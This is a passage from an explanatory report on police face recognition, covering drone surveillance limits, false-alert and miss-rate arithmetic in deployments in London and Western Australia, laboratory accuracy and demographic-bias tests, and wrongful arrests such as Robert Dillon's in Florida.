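A drone faces the same trade-off between angle and resolution as a ceiling camera, but on a larger scale. A drone 100 metres above head height must be 373 metres away horizontally to see a level face at 15 degrees of pitch. At that distance, it would need about 77 times the magnification of the 60-degree lens in the earlier example to record the eyes 20 pixels apart. If it flew close enough to look down at 45 degrees, it would need only 28 times the magnification, but the view of the face would be much worse.

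At high magnification, small movements of the drone shift the picture more. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies distance, altitude and camera motion as the three main difficulties, and notes that they make one another worse. For example, flying higher reduces resolution and increases the risk that something will block the view or the air will distort it.

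Software has to detect a person before it can search for their face, and detection is harder from the air. Nguyen and colleagues report that the accuracy of one standard detector was 50% lower on drone footage from 30 to 100 metres up than on ordinary photographs. These detectors look for whole bodies, which are much larger than faces.

Wide-area systems sacrifice the most detail to cover a large area. Gorgon Stare, a US military system, could watch a city of 10 by 10 km from an altitude of 7 km, with each pixel covering about 15 cm on the ground. A face would be about one pixel wide, so the system might follow someone through the streets but could not recognise them by their face.

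Few error rates are available for face recognition from drones alone. FarSight's results combine drones with other distant or raised cameras. Aykac and colleagues describe drone footage as one of the hardest problems in the programme. Their drone test had only 238 videos of 44 people, and the systems again used body shape and gait as well as the face.

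## What do the error rates mean when police scan a crowd?

When police scan a crowd, almost nobody who passes the camera is on the watchlist, so even a very low false alarm rate can produce as many wrong alerts as right ones. Police figures for 2026 show a much smaller share of wrong alerts, about one in 180 in London and one in 32 in Western Australia. But neither force knows how many people on its watchlist walked past unrecognised, and a turned head is far more likely to cause a miss than a wrong alert.

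### A crowd of 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the system recognises 90% of the listed people, it raises 18 correct alerts. If its false alarm rate (FPIR) is 1 in 10,000, the other 99,980 people trigger about 10 false alerts.

Now suppose that many people have their heads turned toward a phone or a companion, and recognition falls to 50%. The system then raises 10 correct alerts and still about 10 false ones. The operator could lower the threshold to recover some of the misses. If this raises recognition to 70% but increases false alarms tenfold, the system raises 14 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. For each additional listed person it finds, it flags more than 20 additional people by mistake.

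| Situation | Right alerts | Listed people missed | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts per face | Wrong alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recognised | 18 | 2 | 10 | 0.01% | 36% |
| Turned heads, 50% recognised | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Lower threshold, 70% recognised | 14 | 6 | 100 | 0.1% | 88% |

### Wrong alerts per face and per alert

Police usually publish the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This rate is almost the same as FPIR, which excludes the few people on the watchlist from the denominator. The published rate shows how likely an ordinary passer-by is to trigger a wrong alert. It doesn't change when turned heads cut recognition from 90% to 50%, because it doesn't count misses.

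The other measure divides wrong alerts by all alerts. It shows an officer who has just received an alert how likely it is to be wrong. If L listed people and M others walk past,

wrong alerts per alert = M × FPIR / (M × FPIR + L × (1 − FNIR)),

where FNIR is the miss rate. The result depends heavily on L. With 90% recognition and 20 listed people in the crowd, 36% of alerts are wrong. With 200 listed people it would be 5%, and with two it would be 85%, although the software is equally accurate in all three cases.

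The two measures can differ widely, as a trial at London railway stations shows. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At that point there had been about one wrong alert per 330,000 faces scanned, but 100% of alerts were wrong. The trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

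### The Western Australia trial

Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026, using cameras on or near marked police vehicles in 100 deployments at 43 locations. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces and 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong. The force divides the nine wrong alerts by the number of faces to get an error rate of 0.00065%, or one in about 153,000. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.1%.

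The force also reports 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. One alert can probably count under more than one of these headings, since figures from early in the trial add up to 44 outcomes from 33 alerts. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports that those alerts led to 19 arrests, 21 contacts with registered sex offenders and two welfare checks, and that two alerts were wrong.

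The sex offenders came from a separate list kept by the force's offender management division and accounted for half of all alerts. Without that list there would have been about 146 alerts, of which up to nine (6%) could have been wrong. Police can therefore lower the share of wrong alerts by adding people they are likely to meet to the watchlist, without changing the software.

Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, rejects the 0.00065% figure. Its chief executive, Bill Rowlings, accused police of "severely gilding the lily", according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Rowlings says the error rate should depend on how many of the 122 arrests end in conviction. If half of the people arrested are not convicted, he argues, the rate is 50%. He also objects that police scanned almost 1.4 million faces without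 reasonable suspicion.

The police commissioner, Col Blanch, defended the number of wrong alerts as very low, though not zero. He said officers had questioned all nine people, but "No one was arrested. No one made a complaint." He compared an alert to a tip from a member of the public, which officers would follow up in the same way.

Rowlings is right that dividing by every face scanned makes the errors look tiny. But convictions would be a poor substitute, because a court may acquit someone whom the software recognised correctly. They would also leave out the more than half of alerts that did not lead to an arrest. The share of alerts that are wrong measures accuracy more directly, but it doesn't address the objection about suspicion, which would stand even if the software never made a mistake.

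### London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes figures for every deployment in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The figures for January to August add up to about 4.0 million faces, 2,372 alerts and roughly 1,230 arrests. The Met confirmed 13 alerts as false, which is 0.5% of alerts and about one in 300,000 faces. The watchlist usually held 17,000 to 19,000 entries, and the threshold was always 0.64 on the software's own scale.

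These rates are slightly uncertain because the Met estimates the number of faces and lists 37 alerts as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers didn't establish who the person was. If all 37 were wrong, the share of wrong alerts would rise to 2.1%, which is still low for a system that scans people who aren't posing.

| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong per face | Wrong per alert |
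|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, January to August 2026 | about 4.0 million | 2,372 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The Met recorded 10 wrong alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, and eight of the people flagged were Black, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers let four of the 10 walk on and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. Ten cases is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the imbalance. Even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black, chance would produce eight or more Black people out of 10 only about once in 80 such years. The software may not be the only cause. People are more likely to match somebody from their own group, so a watchlist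 with many Black people on it would also produce more wrong alerts for Black passers-by.

Most deployments use cameras on a van, but the Met also tried static cameras in Croydon, in south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. It made more than 170 arrests there, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. According to Sky News' *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial*, more than 470,000 people walked past and one triggered a false alert. Moving the cameras off the van therefore didn't cause many false alerts. It is unknown whether the new position made the system miss more or fewer people.

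### Why deployments don't reveal misses

To calculate a miss rate, police would have to know how many people on the watchlist walked past, but correct alerts reveal only the ones the software recognized. In Western Australia, the system pixelated the faces of people who triggered no alert and deleted their data at once. This protects their privacy, but it also prevents anyone from searching the footage later for people the software missed.

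The number of alerts doesn't show how many listed people the system missed. At Highbury Corner on 25 August 2026, the Met had 19 alerts from 8,546 faces. In Leicester Square on 6 August, it had one from 28,189. Far more listed people may pass through Highbury Corner, or more of the people in Leicester Square may have been looking up at the buildings, which would make their faces harder to match. The Met's record doesn't show which.

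A three-day deployment at the Welsh port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces from 10 sailings and raised no alerts, according to the UK government record *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. Its incorrect alert rate was zero, but a system that could not recognise anyone would also have had a rate of zero.

The London figures show how much room this leaves. If the system recognises a share t of listed people and raises R right alerts, it misses

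R × (1 − t) / t.

The Met had 2,359 alerts in eight months that it did not confirm as false. If all of them were correct and the system recognised 90% of the listed people it scanned, it missed about 260. If it recognised 79%, it missed about 630, and if it recognised 50%, it missed as many as it found. The published error rate would be 0.0003% in all three cases, because it does not count missed people.

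### The National Physical Laboratory's test

Testers can measure misses by sending known people through the crowd. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes such a test, which the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran in 2022 for the Met and South Wales Police. The laboratory recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies for film extras, though most of the youngest were police cadets. They made about 4,000 passes in front of the cameras at five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every pass, so the laboratory knew who had walked by.

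The volunteers were not on the watchlists that police used on the day, so they didn't interrupt the operation. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it twice through the same software, NEC's NeoFace. To measure the recognition rate, it used a watchlist containing the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 police custody photographs of other people. To measure the false alarm rate, it used only the custody photographs, so any alert for a volunteer was wrong. It then divided the false alarm rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a more typical watchlist of 10,000.

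| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alarm rate, 178,000 images | Estimated false alarm rate, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | none seen | under 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

Mansfield's summary gives a recognition rate of 89% at the software's default threshold of 0.60. That was a clear improvement on the Met's trials of 2016 to 2019, in which an earlier version recognised about 72% and raised a false alarm for about one person in 1,000. But the Met now uses a threshold of 0.64, at which the software recognised only 79% in the test. That makes 79% a better guide to the Met's current system than 89%, although the Met may have better software or settings by now.

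The test also suggests why the Met might prefer the higher threshold. The Met's current watchlist is about a tenth the size of the one in the test, so at 0.60 its false alarm rate would be roughly 0.025%. Over 4.0 million faces, that would mean about 1,000 wrong alerts instead of 13. Recognition would rise from 79% to 85%, adding about 180 right alerts. The estimate of 1,000 is rough because it is based on ten false alarms caused by six volunteers, but the tradeoff is much like the one in the crowd of 100,000.

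The test had only 4,000 passes, too few to measure a false alarm rate as low as one in 300,000. Police deployments can measure rates that low because they scan millions of faces and officers check the alerts. Deployments therefore provide the best evidence on wrong alerts, while the test is the best source on misses.

Some conditions in the test made recognition easier. The laboratory took the volunteers' watchlist photographs within a day or so of the walks, whereas a custody photograph may be years old, and the weather was bright on all five days. Sunhats, sunglasses and the compression of the saved video made recognition harder, as did crowding. At the default threshold, the system recognised 91% of volunteers when 70 or fewer people a minute were walking towards the camera and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day it recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77%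 of shorter ones, probably because other people hid them from the camera.

### Looking down at a phone

The laboratory told the volunteers to walk normally. They didn't have to look at the camera and could talk in pairs, so the test includes some turned heads. But the laboratory also told them not to look down at a phone as they approached, so the recognition rates leave out one of the most common reasons for a bowed head. Mansfield accepts that people in a real crowd hide their faces, by accident or on purpose, and explains that the study was about faces the system could process. If one passer-by in five were looking at a phone and the system missed all of them, a recognition rate of 79% would fall to 63%.

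NeoFace has a setting for how frontal a face must be before the software will search for it. In London, the laboratory relaxed this setting from 0.40 to 0.35, along with another for how reliably the software had detected a face. Recognition over the five deployments rose from 85% to 89% at the same threshold, and false alarms rose from 10 to 12. So the software had missed some people because it discarded their faces, not because the faces scored too low. The laboratory changed both settings at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain was due to angle. It couldn't relax them much further, because the servers would have had too many faces to process in real time.

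In Cardiff, the cameras failed in the heat, and staff hurriedly replaced them with a single camera. Faces in the new video were smaller and turned further from the camera. Recognition dropped significantly, which the laboratory noticed only because it knew who had walked past. When it allowed such faces, accuracy returned to its earlier level. Operators can lose many matches by placing a camera badly, and the usual published figures would not show it.

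In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory used the same videos to test a second product, Corsight's Apollo 4. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the system recognised 89% of the volunteers at a threshold of 55, and 83% at a threshold of 63, where there were no false alarms. These thresholds aren't comparable with NEC's. Neither test reports recognition at different head angles, so there is still no measured figure for how many listed people a police system misses because they looked away.

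### Differences between groups

At the default threshold, NEC's software recognised 91% of Asian volunteers, 89% of White volunteers and 86% of Black volunteers. The lowest rate was 83%, for Black women. Mansfield reports that none of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. The result for Black women narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against the conventional limit of 0.05. The test included only 60 Black women, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

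False alarms showed a clearer pattern. At a threshold of 0.64 there were none. At 0.56, 33 volunteers had at least one, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. The laboratory judged this difference significant. A high threshold hides the imbalance because hardly anyone triggers a false alarm, but some people's faces still tend to score higher when compared with strangers' faces. Eight of the Met's 10 wrong alerts involved Black people, which fits that explanation.

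Corsight's software had a similar problem at low thresholds. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expects a false alarm for one passer-by in 1,900 overall, but for about one in 375 Black women. That estimate is also imprecise, because only ten volunteers triggered false alarms at this setting.

The pattern for recognition was different. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men. The laboratory didn't find the variation between groups significant, but a separate Cambridge study found that the software recognised Black men more often than others, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). This means that a Black man on the watchlist is more likely to be stopped than a White man on it, so better recognition isn't obviously an advantage to the people concerned.

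### What police and critics conclude

The Metropolitan Police calls live facial recognition highly accurate. After winning a court challenge to its use in 2026, the force cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year (*Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). The figures support the narrower claim that the Met's alerts are nearly always right, but they can't show that the system finds most of the wanted people who pass it.

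Both sides cite Mansfield's study. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary, emphasises that at some settings the groups don't differ significantly. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British privacy group, replied that the study confirms significant race and sex biases and merely says that police can use settings to reduce them. Both are describing the same false alarm results for race. The study doesn't support the criticism about sex, since recognition rates for men and women didn't differ significantly and almost equal numbers had false alarms at the lowest threshold.

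In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025), Big Brother Watch calls it disturbing that 80% of the people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The group also objects more broadly that scanning more than three million people a year is disproportionate. Better accuracy would not resolve that objection, and could encourage police to scan more people.

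Some warnings have overestimated how common false alarms are. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, gave the example of a 0.1% false alarm rate, at which 100,000 passers-by would trigger 100 wrong alerts, IT Brief Australia reports. The rate in the Western Australia trial turned out to be about 150 times lower, though the warning still applies to an operator who sets the threshold too low.

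### Rules on thresholds, photographs and testing

The College of Policing, which issues professional guidance to police in England and Wales, suggests that the false alarm rate should be below one in 1,000 in most operations. The Met's rate is about 300 times lower. At the College's limit, scanning a crowd of 100,000 would produce 100 wrong alerts, the same number as in the worst case of the opening example. Software can also meet the limit overall but exceed it for one group, as Corsight's does for Black women at a threshold of 50.

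Based on a test of NEC's software alone, Mansfield recommends a threshold of at least 0.60 for that software where operations allow it. The Western Australia Police Force calls its threshold conservative but doesn't give a value. A senior officer must approve each deployment. The force relies on tests by NIST and the National Physical Laboratory as evidence of accuracy, but those tests don't measure how often its own cameras, at their height and angle, miss people.

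A British police standard from 2007 describes how to take custody photographs, with the person facing the camera squarely under even light. According to Aaj TV's *Police expand live facial recognition use across London streets*, the Met's watchlist consists mainly of custody photographs, and stills from security cameras are not accurate enough to use. In Mansfield's study, about 2,000 of the custody photographs failed to enrol at the default settings, some because they showed the face in profile. The laboratory left them out because poor watchlist images had tended to cause more false alerts in earlier deployments.

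The UK government plans to put police use of face recognition under a specific law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, proposes an independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. If those standards limit only false alarms, a force can meet them by raising the threshold until the system hardly ever issues an alert. A minimum recognition rate would prevent that, but checking it would require tests with volunteers placed in the crowd, including some looking at their phones.

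## What happens when investigators search with a camera still?

When police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search it against stored photographs and examine the most similar faces. UK police call this retrospective facial recognition. They ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to police inspectorate figures relayed in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Many of those matches may have been strangers, because the software looks for similar faces whether or not the suspect is among the stored photographs. People then have to notice when none of the candidates is right, which is harder when the head is turned.

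### From a frame to a suspect

An investigator first chooses a still image, which may come from a security camera, a phone or social media. If the suspect's head is turned in one frame, the easiest fix is to choose another, because a few seconds of video may include a moment when the suspect faces the camera.

The investigator then crops the picture to one face, because the software may otherwise search for the wrong person. In a test of the UK system, a small face in the background caused a false recognition. The system also lets an operator mark the eyes by hand and run the search again. The testers did this for 28 images with odd results.

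UK investigators search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The software ranks the photographs most similar to the still, and a trained operator compares them with it. If the operator sees a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Home Office describes the search results as intelligence, not evidence, and says officers must always seek corroboration before they act.

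After a murder in a Coventry nightclub, police matched a picture taken by a member of the public to a man in a database, then found the victim's blood on his clothing, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023). The search gave police a name, and the blood would have been strong evidence however they had found him.

### When the suspect isn't in the gallery

A search with no threshold returns a full list of candidates even if police have never photographed the suspect. With a frontal probe, investigators may at least be able to tell from the scores that the suspect is not in the gallery. The scores below are invented and follow the earlier example of a gallery of a million, in which the highest-scoring stranger scores 0.45.

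| Probe | Top three if the suspect is enrolled | Top three if not |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 0.78 (suspect), 0.45, 0.44 | 0.45, 0.44, 0.41 |
| Turned 60 degrees | 0.45, 0.44, 0.42 (suspect) | 0.45, 0.44, 0.41 |

An enrolled suspect stands out by a wide margin when the probe image is frontal, but when the face is turned, the two lists look almost the same, so the reviewer has to decide from the faces alone.

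A threshold can leave the list empty only if it is high. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the software used for the national database, on a gallery of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were enrolled and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. The last column of the table extends the laboratory's results to 19 million images, using the earlier formula for larger galleries.

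| Threshold | Enrolled people found | False alarm rate, 180,000 images | Projected false alarm rate, 19 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | none seen | – |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | nearly 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | nearly 100% |

The projections are probably too high, because the formula doesn't account for false matches clustering on certain people. Even so, a threshold that rejects most strangers in a test gallery may accept a great many from a national one.

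With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But these were good photographs, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart and the face frontal except in the selfies. The Home Office says the software finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. That figure comes from the same test, so it doesn't show how often the software finds someone from a blurred still of a turned head.

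### Edited probes

Some police have edited stills that gave poor results. Clare Garvie documented the practice in New York in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, a 2019 report for Georgetown University's law school. Officers replaced an open mouth with a closed one from a picture of somebody else, and used three-dimensional modelling software to turn faces towards the camera. In 2017, a pixelated still of a man stealing beer produced no useful candidates. Detectives thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead, picked a man from the results and arrested him.

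If investigators paste in a mouth or generate the hidden half of a turned head, the software searches for people who resemble the invented parts as well as the real ones. Marking the eyes or correcting the brightness adds no new features to the face.

Garvie's evidence shows what officers did, but not how often it led them to the wrong person. In the closest experiment, by Norman and Farid, turning faces to the front made ArcFace worse at picking the right person from a lineup. However, they altered the lineup pictures instead of the probe, and the right person was always in the lineup. The result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't provide an error rate for edited police stills.

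### How well people check the candidates

Comparing a probe with a candidate list is harder than comparing two random faces, because the software has already picked out the people who look most like the suspect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on lists that software had drawn from a large collection of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

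The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), part of a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Florida, puts the average error rate of professional examiners at about 30% on simulated searches. The ACLU is arguing a case in the complaint, but its figure is similar to the experiment's.

Examiners do much better when they have time and proper tools. For a study published in 2018, Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave examiners difficult pairs of frontal photographs and up to three months to compare them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. A police force that relies on a quick look by an ordinary officer shouldn't expect the examiners' accuracy.

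A turned head makes the comparison harder for people too. Parde and colleagues tested students, who lost accuracy when one face was in profile, and lost more when they had to tell identical twins apart. A search of a gallery of millions selects candidates who resemble the person in the still, so the reviewer's task is probably harder than telling unrelated people apart and easier than telling twins apart. Trained examiners may lose less accuracy with angle than the students did.

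The computer's result can also sway the reviewer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were. Some pairs were labelled as already judged the same or different by a person or a computer. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, and the supposed source of the judgement made no difference. The volunteers were no worse at telling people apart, but they became more willing to agree with the label.

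That experiment used labels rather than ranked lists, but a first place or a high score may well have a similar effect. The experiment also casts doubt on how much a second reviewer adds, because an investigating officer who receives a candidate from an operator knows that the software returned that face and that a colleague saw a likeness. A second reviewer who had to pick from the whole list, without knowing the first reviewer's choice, would provide a more independent check.

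### Different error rates for different groups

The laboratory's test of the UK software found large differences in false alarm rates between ethnic groups. The table shows the share of searches for unenrolled people that returned a candidate scoring above the threshold.

| Person in the probe | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
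| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for an unenrolled Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a stranger as one for a White woman. The differences in false alarms between White volunteers and both Black and Asian volunteers were statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false alarms, but the software missed more enrolled people, finding 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers.

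These errors affect the stranger the software picks, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the still. Most candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the still, so false alarms in searches for Black women fall mainly on other Black women.

The mix of people police search for also affects who wrongly comes first. The laboratory estimated who would come first in searches for unenrolled people if the probes followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black people made up just under 10% of those arrests. They would be 14% of the top candidates with no threshold, and 25% with a threshold of 0.70. But at that threshold only 13% of such searches would return anyone, so about three in 100 searches would put a Black stranger first, compared with 14 in 100 with no threshold. A threshold can therefore make the errors more uneven across groups while still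 protecting people in every group.

The test gallery, unlike the national database, contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people, so the percentages for candidates would differ in real searches. The test also used good photographs and did not compare head angles, so it doesn't show whether turned faces widen the gap between groups.

### Why police reversed a higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that it produced too few leads. Police documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but left a once effective tactic with "results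 of limited benefit".

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. If q is the share of searches in which the suspect is enrolled, then

searches with a possible match = q × (1 − FNIR) + (1 − q) × FPIR.

If searches at the higher threshold returned no strangers and still found 92% of the suspects who were in the gallery, as searches at a threshold of 0.90 did in the laboratory's test, then only about 15% of all searches were for someone in the gallery. Even if searches at the lower threshold found every one of those people, nearly three-quarters of the lists returned at that threshold would have contained only strangers.

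Suppose the stills were so poor that the higher threshold found only 30% of enrolled suspects. About 47% of searches would then have been for people in the gallery, and up to five-sixths of the lists at the lower threshold could have included the right person. The forces would then have had good reason to complain. Turned heads make this second explanation more plausible because they lower the scores of correct matches. Checking a sample of old searches whose outcome is now known would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

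The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the system used. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. In December 2025, the department planned to begin operational tests in early 2026.

### The inspectorate's report

When the Home Office published the laboratory's results, it also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police in England and Wales, to carry out an inspection. The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026.

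UK police inspectors found that users of retrospective facial recognition (RFR) had uploaded search images that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

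Police forces did not always record their searches, CaraComp notes, which makes mistakes difficult to find afterwards. Police documents show that by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database. That is somewhat reassuring after hundreds of thousands of searches, but it doesn't show how many people officers questioned by mistake. A force that kept no record of a search also might not connect it with a later error.

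Pete Fussey, a professor who used to advise police on face recognition, told the Guardian that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny and that the inspectors had found investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks. Ben Russell, the police lead on face recognition, said the police remained committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

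### Robert Dillon's arrest

The Florida lawsuit shows how one weak match can pass every check. The account below comes from the complaint, so it gives the plaintiff's side, and the court has not yet decided the case. The City of Jacksonville Beach told News From The States that it doesn't comment on pending litigation.

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. A police officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's security video. In the photographs, the man's face was low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. According to the complaint, police probably searched with these photographs instead of a frame exported from the video.

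The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The figure was a similarity score, so it did not mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. According to the complaint, the investigating officer did not learn how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

The officer telephoned Dillon, who said that he had never visited the city and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Police then showed six photographs, including Dillon's, to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and said she was "100% percent sure". She had not seen the man approach the girl, but had described him as a regular customer. A check of licence plate readers found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. The officer's application for an arrest warrant omitted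 this result, the phone call and the poor quality of the probe image.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but he needed nearly a year to clear his record, according to Good Morning America.

The manager's choice depended on the software's match, so it was not independent evidence. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the video. Police normally choose the other people in a lineup because they resemble the suspect. Dillon was therefore likely to look more like the real offender than the others, and a witness with a good memory could pick him for that reason alone.

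The turned head may have contributed to the false match, but so may the shadow, the low resolution and the fact that the still was a photo of a screen. The real offender may also have been missing from the gallery, in which case even a sharp frontal still could have returned Dillon as a lookalike. Nobody has published a search that changes one of these conditions at a time, so the error can't be attributed to the angle. Better frames may have been available, because the manager had seen the man several times before. According to the complaint, police never looked for him in older video.

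### Other wrongful arrests

There was another case like Dillon's in the area. In June 2026 Action News Jax reported that Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, had spent more than 50 days in jail over a vehicle theft in Jacksonville (*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026)). The ACLU says in its complaint that he was held for nearly three months. Common Dreams reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina. The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators".

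In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes a third case, involving a 38-year-old man she calls Nick. His arrest by Jacksonville officers cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report was not removed as it should have been. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, trade journalist McConvey (2026) blames police for treating candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, had earlier expressed the same view, saying that if an officer offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

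The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match. In more than half of them, a witness then picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. In New Jersey in 2019, police arrested Nijeer Parks after an officer confirmed the match by eye, although Parks had been miles away and could prove it. He spent ten days in jail. The complaint's list gives the head angle only for Dillon's case, so it can't show whether wrongful arrests are more common when the face in the probe image is turned.

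The count of fifteen is a minimum because it includes only cases that became public. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of searches and arrests, which is not available.

### What police gain from the searches

Police can point to serious crimes they solved quickly. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government guide, describes a case in which a woman reported that a stranger had tried to attack her when she got off a bus. South Wales Police matched security video of the man to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier and arrested him within 48 hours. He is serving a life sentence. The age of the photograph shows that a search can succeed in much worse conditions than in the laboratory's test.

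How often searches help is less clear, because forces count different things:

| Searches | Result counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK police, year to March 2026 | At least one possible match | 74% |
| New York police, 2018 | Possible match | 26% |
| New York police, 2018 | Arrest | 14% |
| Police Scotland | Positive match or lead | 2% |

James O'Neill, then New York City's police commissioner, wrote in the New York Times in 2019 that 7,024 requests had produced 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests. Arrests are a better measure of usefulness than possible matches, but the figures don't show how many of those arrested were guilty.

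The Scottish figure comes from the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, which found 81 positive matches or leads in 4,006 searches. Of these, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a separate database of child abuse images. The gap between 2% and 74% shows that counting possible matches is a poor way to measure success. It doesn't show that nearly all possible matches are wrong, because the searches came from different forces and periods.

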